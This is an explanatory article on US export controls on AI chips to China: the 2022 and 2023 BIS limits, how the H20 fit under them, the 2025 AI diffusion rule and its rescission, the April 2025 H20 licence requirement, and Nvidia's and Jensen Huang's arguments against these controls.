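# Jensen Huang and Nvidia on the AI diffusion rule and the 2025 H20 ban

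## US chip export controls and the H20 before 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of its most powerful artificial-intelligence chips to China. The restrictions heavily affect Nvidia, the Californian company that designs the processors most AI developers use. In 2025 Nvidia publicly fought both the January AI diffusion rule, which set worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips, and an April licence requirement that stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China.

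Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the company's main public voice on the controls. He discusses their cost on earnings calls and comments freely on how fast China is catching up. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, quotes his view that "China is right behind us" but says leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia's chips.

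### Who writes the controls, and how

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these export controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Its main tool is the licence requirement, which bars a company from shipping a given item to a given place or buyer until the government gives permission.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. It presumes approval for some destinations but presumes denial for advanced chips going to China, so for those chips the requirement works as a ban. According to Game Industry Library's summary of Nvidia's 2025 annual report, the company had received no licences to ship restricted products to China.

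The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually imposes a requirement by publishing a rule. The chip rules were "interim final" rules, so BIS put them in force first and took comments afterwards. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS answered 43 comments on the 2022 rule, several of which complained about the lack of warning. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

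BIS can act more quickly by writing to a single company to say that a particular export needs a licence or would break an existing restriction. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants tighter controls, calls this an "is informed" letter in *The H20 Problem* and expects one to stop shipments immediately. It contrasts this with a "red flag" letter, which obliges the company to investigate a suspicious order but does not itself halt the sale. An "is informed" letter needs no published rule or comment period, so the public may learn of it only when the company tells its investors. The H20 requirement became public this way in April 2025, when Nvidia (2025) reported that the government had informed it on 9 April.

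### The limits of 2022 and 2023

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chip-making equipment. The bureau justified the rule by arguing that China could use AI models trained on advanced chips to design weapons, speed up military decisions and extend surveillance.

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both. According to Fierce Electronics, Nvidia then produced the A800 and H800, which it could still sell in China. Nvidia avoided the rule by slowing the connection between chips. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* lists the A800's chip-to-chip speed as 400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), compared with 600 GB/s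 for the A100.

That did not reduce the speed of arithmetic, which makes up most of the work of training a model. BIS later conceded that chips below its 2022 limits had "nearly comparable" training capability. According to the Institute for Progress, the H800 was on the market for nearly seven months before BIS blocked it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s that Nvidia had sold legally.

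BIS announced the replacement limits on 17 October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed but kept the threshold for processing performance, according to JD Supra's *Commerce Department Strengthens Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Controls*. It also added a measure of performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a buyer could replace one restricted chip with several smaller ones.

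The 2023 rule sorts data-centre chips by total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power worked through below, and by density:

| Treatment for China | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Licence required | 4,800 or more | any |
| Licence required | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Notice to BIS could replace a licence | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Notice to BIS could replace a licence | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

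For chips in the lower two rows, an exporter could notify BIS and ship after 25 days if the government raised no objection. Chips not meant for data centres, such as gaming cards, were exempt from the limits if their TPP was below 4,800.

BIS also extended the licence requirement to more countries after seeing reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centres abroad. It wanted to hinder diversion, the movement of controlled chips to buyers or countries that aren't allowed to have them. For most of the added countries, it reviewed applications with a presumption of approval. The diffusion rule of January 2025 applied the same reasoning to the whole world.

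Before 2025, BIS had already heard an argument that Huang would press that year. A member of Congress had passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the vacuum left by controls. BIS replied that it shared the concern about controls that only the United States imposes and intended to keep its own as focused as possible.

### Working out TPP for the H20 and the H100

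The Bureau of Industry and Security defines TPP by a short formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. AI models consist largely of such steps. Manufacturers conventionally count each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is the speed they advertise, usually in TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. TPP is therefore the advertised speed times the bit length. A chip that manages 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, has a TPP of 4,800.

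If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, BIS counts the highest score. BIS also uses the chip's "dense" speed, which is measured without sparsity, a feature that lets Nvidia's chips skip some of the zeros in a suitably prepared model. Sparsity doubles the speed on the data sheet.

The H20's speed is oddly hard to source. A would-be buyer on Nvidia's developer forum, posting as 12150073, in *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, could not find an official data sheet, and the reply was to ask the sales team. The figures in circulation come from analysts and the trade press. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* lists 296 TFLOPS at 8 bits and 148 at 16 bits. Both give the same result:

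296 × 8 = 148 × 16 = 2,368

For the H100, Nvidia's product page advertises 3,958 TFLOPS at 8 bits, but that is the speed with sparsity. The dense speed is half of it, 1,979:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The H100 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20 and 3.3 times the TPP at which a chip needs a licence regardless of its performance density. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly puts the H200, an H100 with better memory, at over six times the H20's processing power. Some published comparisons mistakenly mix sparse and dense figures. TechInsights' *Trump Approves H200 Exports to China* (2025), for example, reports a gap of 13 times by comparing a sparse figure of 3,958 TFLOPS with a dense figure of 296.

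Calculating the H20's performance density requires the chip's area. Nvidia (2022) gives 814 square millimetres for the H100. If the H20 uses the same piece of silicon, which is likely for a cut-down version of the same design, its performance density is about 2.9.

| | H20 | H100 (SXM version) | Limit in the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 4,800, or less depending on density |
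| Performance density | about 2.9 | about 19.4 | 1.6, 3.2 or 5.92, depending on TPP |
| Memory | 96 GB | 80 GB | none |
| Memory bandwidth | 4.0 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | none |
| Chip-to-chip link | 900 GB/s | 900 GB/s | none |

The H20 falls narrowly outside the controls. Its TPP is 2,368, and with a density of 2.9 it would have entered the notification band at 2,400. At its actual TPP, it would need a density of at least 3.2 to be covered. Nvidia therefore needed neither a licence nor a notice to sell it.

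Nvidia deliberately designed the H20 to stay within the new limits. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023), published on 9 November 2023, about three weeks after BIS announced those limits, reported that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips. It described the company as "perfectly straddling the line".

### What the limits left untouched

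The H20 equals or beats the H100 in the lower rows of the table, which show how fast a chip can read its own memory and pass data to neighbouring chips. The 2023 rule set no limit on either speed.

Memory bandwidth matters most for inference, which is running a trained model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's parameters in memory. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, which the H20 can read in 17.5 milliseconds and the H100 in about 21. For a single user, that limits the H20 to roughly 57 tokens per second and the H100 to 48. The H100's limit is lower even though it has nearly seven times the processing power, because it spends much of its time waiting for data.

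The estimate fits the report by Patel and colleagues that the H20 outperforms the H100 by more than 20% in running language models. Nvidia's H200 shows the same effect. It has the same processing speed as the H100 but 43% more memory bandwidth, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* finds that it produces materially more tokens per second where memory is the constraint. The H20's advantage shrinks when it serves many users at once or processes a long prompt, because it then does more arithmetic for each byte it reads and its slower processing starts to limit it.

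The H20 is weak at training. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), memory bandwidth usually limits inference, while processing power usually limits training. BIS had written its thresholds with training in mind, and by that standard the H20 was a fair result, because it complied and was poor at training. Inference later became more important as developers began to use it to generate training data and to let models reason at length before answering. The Institute for Progress called the H20 a loophole for this reason. The think tank was campaigning for a ban, but its account of what the 2023 limits measured is correct.

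The link between chips matters because developers train large models by splitting the work across thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange partial results. In its technical paper on the H100, Nvidia says that cutting training from months to days requires fast communication between every processor in a cluster, and that the standard connection inside a server, at 128 GB/s, creates a bottleneck. Nvidia's own link carries 900 GB/s. Because BIS had removed connection speed from its test, Nvidia could give the H20 the full link that it had held back from the A800. About seven H20s equal one H100 in raw arithmetic. Building a supercomputer from H20s is therefore inefficient, requiring more hardware and electricity, but a company that cannot buy H100s may still do it.

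One restriction still applied to the H20. A separate provision requires a licence to export even ordinary chips to China if they will go into a "supercomputer", which the regulations define by its total performance. The Institute for Progress estimates that about 2,700 H20s in one data centre are enough to qualify. But the provision applies only if the exporter knows or has reason to believe that the buyer will use the chips that way. A customer's plans for a data centre are much harder to establish than a chip's TPP, which can be checked against a data sheet before the chip ships, and the exporter who would have to ask about those plans has an interest in making the sale.

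### Nvidia's stake at the start of 2025

Nvidia's revenue was $130.5 billion in the financial year that ended on 26 January 2025, more than twice the previous year's (Nvidia, 2025). China accounted for about 15% of revenue, according to Fortune (2025), which implies Chinese sales of a little under $20 billion.

Huang told investors that February that sales to China were half of what they had been before the controls. He must have meant half as a share of revenue, because half in dollars would imply that Nvidia had been selling nearly $40 billion a year to China before October 2022, more than its total revenue at the time. Nvidia's China business had shrunk relative to its booming sales elsewhere, which was a real loss, but the controls had not halved its revenue from China.

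Meanwhile, demand for the H20 was rising. DeepSeek's new model had wiped nearly $600 billion off Nvidia's market value in one day because it seemed to show that developers needed far fewer chips. But a second report by Fortune (2025) said the same model had spurred Chinese companies to buy more of Nvidia's chips. Some may also have been stocking up in case President Trump tightened the rules.

Sales outside the United States made up about 53% of Nvidia's revenue, or around $69 billion, according to the Game Industry Library summary of the annual report. That was more than three times the figure for China. A ban on the H20 could cost Nvidia at most its business in China, whereas worldwide licensing exposed a much larger share of its sales to regulation.

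## The AI diffusion rule: Nvidia's objections and the two rescissions

The Biden administration released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule would have required a licence to send the most advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and it gave companies until 15 May to comply. Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

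The diffusion rule applied to the chips that the 2023 limits barred from China outright. The H20 fell below those limits, so the rule did not cover it. Nvidia was concerned about the rule's effect on its business outside China.

### How the rule would have worked

The rule begins at page 4544 of volume 90 of the Federal Register, and AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces most of its text. BIS divided the world into three groups. Companies based in the United States or 18 close allies, such as Japan, Taiwan and Germany, could buy unlimited chips for use in those countries. Exports to China, the other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau still faced a presumption of denial. The middle group contained everyone else, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland. It had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial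 Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

Each middle country had a cap of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) on the chips it could receive under licence from 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval until a country reached its cap and refuse applications after that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the cap in H100s was:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

That matches the 50,000 "advanced GPUs" (the kind of chip Nvidia sells) in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A government that signed an agreement with Washington on export controls and security could double its cap.

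Because the cap counted processing power, it would have covered fewer chips of each new generation. *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which Claude's developer Anthropic submitted to BIS, gives the speed of Nvidia's newer GB200 as 2,500 TFLOPS at 16 bits. That is a TPP of 40,000, so a country could have bought only 19,750 GB200s before reaching its cap.

Many purchases would not have counted towards the cap. A buyer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this exception. It called the change an improvement because exporters already needed licences for some of these countries.

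Data-centre operators could also apply for approved status. Their chips had separate limits and did not count towards the host country's cap, as BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. "Universal" status was for companies from the United States and the 18 allies. They could build in most of the world, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one country outside the allied group, and no more than 25% outside the group in total. US companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. "National" status was also open to companies from the middle group. It gave each company its own allowance in a given country, which grew each quarter.

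| Limit | TPP | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap with a government agreement | up to 1,580 million | 99,800 |
| Operator with national status, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Operator with national status, 2027 | 5,064 million | 319,900 |

By 2027 a single approved company could have held more than six times its host country's basic cap. In exchange, operators had to report their chips to BIS twice a year, meet security standards that included a ban on windows in server rooms, and show that they did not depend on advanced chips from Chinese companies. National status also required an agreement between the host government and the United States.

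The rule's other new control covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models to any destination, with an exception for companies from allied countries that stored them securely. BIS would have denied licences by default for companies based outside those countries. Published weights were exempt, and so was any closed model that took less computation to train than it would take to match the best published one. The threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved.

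### The Biden administration's reasons

The White House wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries while having "the world's AI" run "on American rails". It also wanted to stop smuggling and close gaps in the earlier controls.

Those aims conflict, since the easiest way to make other countries depend on American chips is to sell them as many as they want. The rule tried to reconcile them by offering more chips to buyers who accepted American security terms. According to the law firm Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the administration was also responding to growing demand from countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had their own ambitions and foreign policies.

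### Nvidia's objections

Ned Finkle, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, attacked the rule on Nvidia's blog the day it was released. This was unusual for the company. According to Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration* (2025), Nvidia often left policy arguments to trade associations, and in December Huang had held back from criticising new controls on chip-making equipment. Finkle twice praised the first Trump administration and looked forward to "a return to policies that strengthen American leadership". He was presumably writing for the incoming administration, since the inauguration was a week away.

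Finkle called the rule a "sweeping overreach". "Sweeping" is fair, and the think tank CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* uses the same word and adds "interventionist". Finkle also called the rule unprecedented, and the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* confirms that it would have imposed the first US export controls on model weights. The White House said that "no restrictions" applied to allies, but the regulation required each buyer to certify that it would not, without permission, resell the chips outside the allied group or rent them to outsiders for training the most advanced models. Whether the rule was an overreach depends on how much it would have improved security.

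Finkle exaggerated when he said the rule controlled how American chips and software are "designed and marketed globally". BIS was regulating where companies could send chips and who could use them. A chip's design and marketing mattered only in deciding whether it counted as a data-centre product.

The complaint that officials had drafted the rule "in secret and without proper legislative review" is half right. The White House said it had spent ten months talking to industry, foreign governments and members of Congress from both parties. But the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as another interim final rule without first publishing a draft, and all 67 comments in the Federal Register record came afterwards (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). The complaint about Congress is weaker, because the Export Control Reform Act had already given the executive branch this power.

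Finkle's claim that the rule would control technology "already widely available in mainstream gaming PCs" is misleading, because it implies that gaming PCs faced new restrictions, which they did not. Gaming and data-centre chips do share much of their technology, but the rule had an exception for chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Exporters could send those to most of the world without a licence, and to China after notifying BIS.

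The central dispute was over Finkle's assertion that the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security", which was plainly too strong. If a buyer in a third country can resell a chip or rent it out, as BIS had feared since 2023, controlling only exports to China will not keep Chinese users from getting access to it. A licence requirement at least makes the exporter identify the buyer. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* argued more broadly that controlling computing power was the most promising way to steer AI capability towards America and its allies. A better objection, which Finkle did not make, is that the caps applied equally to countries with a smuggling problem and countries without one.

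Finkle also predicted that the rule would weaken American competitiveness. Huang developed this argument in the spring in a meeting with the House Foreign Affairs Committee. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling 'tall tales'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Huang said Nvidia was already being pushed out of China and that the rule would force it to "similarly retreat from the rest of the world". Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese alternative, was already building data centres in other countries and would take Nvidia's place.

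The caps don't justify the word "retreat". At Anthropic's valuation of roughly $40 million for 1,700 H100s, or about $23,500 each, a full country cap was worth about $1.2 billion. Few of the 120 countries were likely to buy that much by 2027. The limits would have mattered most to the handful of countries planning very large data centres, which were valuable customers. Even in those countries, an operator with approved status could go far beyond the country cap. To get that status, it had to give up advanced Chinese chips, a condition that would have helped Nvidia against Huawei.

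It is harder to say whether Huawei could have served the remaining buyers. According to Anthropic's comment, Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, had half the computing performance per watt of the GB200. The comment also cited an estimate that only 20% of the chips produced for an earlier Ascend model were free of defects. These figures suggest that Huawei had few good chips to spare for export in 2025. Over several years, though, Huawei might have improved, since a country at its cap would have had a strong reason to help it. Nobody can check the prediction against events because BIS never enforced the rule.

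### Anthropic's support and Nvidia's reply

Anthropic filed its comment on 29 April 2025 and summarised it the next day in *Securing America's compute advantage*. It asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule. Like Finkle, it cited the first Trump administration's record, but it credited that administration with starting the controls on China rather than with leaving industry alone.

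Its main argument was that the controls would hold China at the performance level of older chips while everyone else's improved, so by 2027 a country limited to those chips could face training costs ten times higher. Anthropic expected powerful AI to arrive around then and thought the first country to build it would gain a decisive advantage. Delay would also give Chinese companies longer to stockpile chips and smuggle them through third countries.

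Anthropic warned that smugglers could place several orders, each just under the rule's 1,700-chip limit. It said BIS should lower the limit and receive more money for enforcement. It also thought that middle-group countries with secure data centres should be able to obtain more chips through government agreements.

Anthropic's evidence for the value of export controls included DeepSeek, which had relied largely on chips that Nvidia sold to China legally. That is a reason to tighten the limits on China, but it is little help in judging whether Poland or India needs a cap under the rule.

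The post also mentioned smugglers who had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed chips with live lobsters. An Nvidia spokesperson told reporters that American companies should innovate rather than "tell tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators to win the AI race. Anthropic replied that national security mattered more than any one company's interest and that shell companies and smuggling were well documented.

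Both companies had a financial interest. Nvidia sells the chips, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would have had fewer of them. Nvidia's reply was evasive. The size of a server makes it doubtful that anyone carries one under a coat, but Anthropic had also cited documented cases involving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of chips. Smuggling on that scale would more plausibly go by ordinary freight to a shell company. Nvidia's comments, as Nolan reported them, did not address those cases.

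### The announced rescission of May 2025

Commerce announced the withdrawal in a press release that exists in two versions, a PDF dated 12 May 2025 and a web page dated 13 May, three and two days before companies had to comply. Commerce "announced" a rescission in the web version, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), but "initiated" one in the PDF. The PDF's wording was closer to the legal position, because withdrawing a regulation requires another regulation. BIS said it would publish one, along with a replacement rule.

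Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, made the practical change by telling its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". The same day, BIS issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's Ascend chips, on the use of American chips to train Chinese models and on protecting supply chains against diversion.

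The withdrawal gave Nvidia what it had asked for, and Huang said afterward that the rule's assumptions had been flawed. Finkle's statement and Huang's appeal to the House committee show that Nvidia lobbied openly against the rule, but they do not establish what persuaded the administration to withdraw it.

The evidence for Nvidia's influence is the timing and the overlap between its arguments and Commerce's, especially the one about innovation. But Nvidia was not the only objector. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and from American allies, and Finkle's statement does not include Commerce's argument about second-tier status. A new president also needs little persuading to drop a predecessor's last-minute regulation. Only a month earlier, the same administration had acted against Nvidia's interests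 by stopping sales of the H20. Nvidia probably helped turn the administration against the rule, but nothing on the public record shows that its influence was decisive.

### A rule in force but not enforced

BIS did not send its follow-up, a draft called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House office that reviews regulations until 26 February 2026. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), the government's regulatory agenda described the plan as rescinding parts of the diffusion rule and creating "a more streamlined framework" for sending American AI technology abroad. On 13 March the review office announced that BIS had withdrawn the draft. The blog found no public explanation for the withdrawal.

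Meanwhile Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, had asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the May 2025 press release was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it takes effect and gives Congress 60 days to reject it by a special procedure.

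GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*, issued on 12 May 2026, treated the press release as two separate actions. Commerce had not taken the steps needed to change the regulations, so the planned rescission was not yet final and the diffusion rule remained legally in effect. But the order not to enforce the diffusion rule was final and applied to every exporter. GAO concluded that this order was itself a rule and that Commerce should have submitted it to Congress.

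Commerce had argued that it was only using its discretion over enforcement. GAO accepts that defence when an agency sets priorities or delays penalties but leaves the underlying duty in place. Commerce had set aside the duties themselves, and it had told GAO that doing so would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties". GAO cited that statement as evidence that the order changed companies' rights and obligations. Finkle's complaint about legislative review applies better to how Commerce ended the rule than to how it introduced it.

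The decision did not make BIS start enforcing the diffusion rule, but the law firm Pillsbury advised exporters to keep checking transactions against it. The government has five years to bring a case over an export violation, and companies had only a press release to rely on.

### The formal rescission of November 2026

BIS released a new interim final rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect when it was published four days later. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

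The new rule removed most of the diffusion rule, including the control on model weights and several licence exceptions. Morrison Foerster identifies two parts that survived. One exempts private companies from needing a licence to receive advanced chips for development, manufacture or storage, provided the final customers are outside China and the other embargoed countries. The other extends US export rules to advanced chips made abroad with American technology, regardless of destination. The second part matters for Nvidia because manufacturers in Asia make its chips.

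There is no longer a worldwide licence requirement or a cap on any country. The licence requirements that applied to certain countries before the diffusion rule are back. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Commerce can add more countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one.

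The rule also restricts remote access, meaning the use of chips over the internet without importing them. BIS had taken the position in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. A Chinese company could therefore legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. In H100s, that is:

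12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

The threshold applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked system. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such customers. Data centres that were providing this much computing power before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or they may lose access to future exports. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt.

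These additions count against Finkle's claim that controls outside China would do nothing for security. An administration that had called the diffusion rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" still concluded that it needed to require licences in third countries. But it chose five countries because of diversion risk and left out most of the middle group, which supports the narrower complaint that the Biden administration had restricted too many countries.

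## The April 2025 H20 ban and Huang's case that export controls failed

On 15 April 2025 Nvidia told investors that it now needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. It had not needed one before because the chip was just under the 2023 limits. The new requirement stopped a business worth several billion dollars a quarter. Five weeks later Huang told journalists in Taipei that US export controls on AI chips for China had failed altogether.

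### The licence requirement

According to Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice that US companies file to report events that shareholders should know about, the government told Nvidia on 9 April that exporting the H20 to China required a licence. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future".

The requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, the speed of its link to other chips, or a combination of the two. It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to the other countries under a US arms embargo. It also applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in those places, so a Chinese company could not avoid it by ordering H20s for a data centre in Malaysia.

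The 2023 rule had limited neither of those speeds. The April requirement covered both, using the H20 as the benchmark. Nvidia could still design a slower chip for China, but it could not sell a near copy of the H20 under a new name.

The government said the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The older supercomputer provision depended on what the exporter knew of the buyer's plans, but the new requirement applied regardless. A few thousand H20s in one data centre are enough to meet the legal definition of a supercomputer. But a cluster of that size could serve a commercial chatbot as easily as a weapons laboratory, and the filing contains no evidence about actual buyers.

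### Charges and lost sales

The ban left Nvidia with stock it could not sell and took away future revenue. Nvidia reported both effects on 28 May, in its results for the quarter that ended on 27 April.

| Item | Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Charge forecast on 15 April | up to about $5.5 billion | cost |
| Charge booked for the quarter | $4.5 billion | cost |
| H20 sales before the requirement | $4.6 billion | revenue received |
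| H20 sales Nvidia could not ship that quarter | $2.5 billion | revenue lost |
| H20 sales missing from the next quarter's forecast | about $8.0 billion | revenue Nvidia expected to lose |

The charge covered H20 stock and Nvidia's commitments to buy more from its suppliers. Nvidia had designed the chip mainly for China, so few other customers wanted it. Twelve days before the quarter ended, Nvidia estimated the charge at up to $5.5 billion. Chief financial officer Colette Kress said in May that the final figure was about $1 billion lower because the company had reused some materials. The charge cut Nvidia's adjusted gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of the products) from 71.3% to 61.0%.

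The lost sales come to $10.5 billion over the two quarters, the figure in the headline *Nvidia's CEO blasted Trump policy that will cost the company $10.5 billion* (Sternlicht, 2025). Adding the charge to get a total of $15 billion would count the cost of the chips twice. Suppose Nvidia has spent $4 on a chip that it expects to sell for $10. It makes $6 if it sells the chip and loses $4 if it has to scrap it, so the ban leaves it $10 worse off, which is the price of the lost sale and already includes the $4.

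Nvidia could absorb the loss. Its revenue for the quarter still rose 69% from a year earlier, to $44.1 billion. It forecast $45 billion for the next quarter. With the H20, the forecast would have been $53 billion, about 15% of it from that chip. In June Huang told CNN that Nvidia's forecasts would no longer include China (Rogelberg, 2025, *Nvidia is nixing China from its financial forecasts*).

### Huang's argument at Computex

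Huang spoke on 21 May 2025 at Computex, Taiwan's main technology show, about a week after the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the diffusion rule. "I think, all in all, the export control was a failure," he said, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a 'failure'* (2025). He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen to 50%, from nearly 95% when President Biden took office. He called Chinese companies talented and determined, and said the controls had given them "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to develop faster.

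Huang also said that Chinese customers who could not get Nvidia's chips would use the "second best". He expected the Chinese market to be worth $50 billion in 2026 and thought it would be a shame for the United States to miss the tax revenue and jobs. Dyos (2025), in *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips*, reports that Huang wanted China's developers to work on Nvidia's systems "or at least on American technology".

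The argument needs three premises:

1. The controls cost Nvidia about half of the Chinese market.
2. Chinese chipmakers took that business and grew faster than they would have without the controls.
3. The controls were meant to keep China using American technology, or at least should have been.

Huang stated the first two. He left the third mostly implicit, but without it a loss of market share does not show that the policy failed.

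### Where the market-share figures come from

The figures are Huang's own. Neither AFP nor Dyos gives a method or an independent source, and Nvidia declined to tell Dyos anything more. Market share could mean share of revenue, chips or computing power, and these would differ a lot if Chinese chips were cheaper or slower than Nvidia's.

They are also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company had expected to sell about $8 billion of H20s in one quarter, a rate of $32 billion a year. That is nearly two thirds of the $50 billion Huang predicted for the whole Chinese market in 2026. Customers may have been stockpiling, which would make $8 billion a poor guide to a normal quarter, or Huang may have been measuring something other than revenue. A large fall in Nvidia's share is still plausible, since the controls had kept its best chips out of China.

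The fall in Nvidia's market share is weak evidence that the controls failed, because a rule that bars a company from selling its best products will reduce its share if the rule works. The AI chip controls also may not have caused the whole fall, since Huang measured it from January 2021 and they began in October 2022.

### Whether Chinese chipmaking would have grown anyway

China's drive for its own chips began before the controls Huang was attacking. *DeepSeek开源昇腾平台生产级推理代码DeepInfer 已承接V4.1 Flash流量* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), traces it to May 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. Many Chinese technology companies then realised for the first time how suddenly they could lose access to a chip or an operating system.

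This only partly answers Huang. The 2019 listing was also an American export restriction, so it supports his general point that cutting China off encourages it to build its own chips. By his figures, Nvidia still had nearly 95% of the market 20 months later. Chinese companies had a motive to switch, but they seem to have done little switching while they could still buy Nvidia's best chips. The later controls very probably sped up the switch. Chinese government support and the size of the market would have produced some growth in Chinese chipmaking without them, but nobody can say how much.

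Huang also treated "the export control" as one policy when it was at least two. Restrictions on chips send Chinese customers to Huawei, while restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how many good chips Huawei can supply. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, written for Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) found that Huawei's manufacturer cannot pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's because China cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, called lithography machines. They doubted that China would have its own before 2030. Ending all the controls would therefore have removed the main obstacle facing Huawei, the rival Huang was warning about.

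### What the controls were for

BIS had justified the 2022 controls on military and surveillance grounds. A Commerce spokesperson quoted by Dyos said they were meant to "keep advanced technologies out of the wrong hands". The agency knew it was restricting an American company's exports, and protecting Nvidia's sales was not one of its aims.

Huang came close to conceding this in June, when he told CNN that "the goals of the export controls are not being achieved" but then referred to "whatever those goals are". He was right to ask for clear goals and regular tests of them, but he had already called the policy a failure without saying which goal it had missed.

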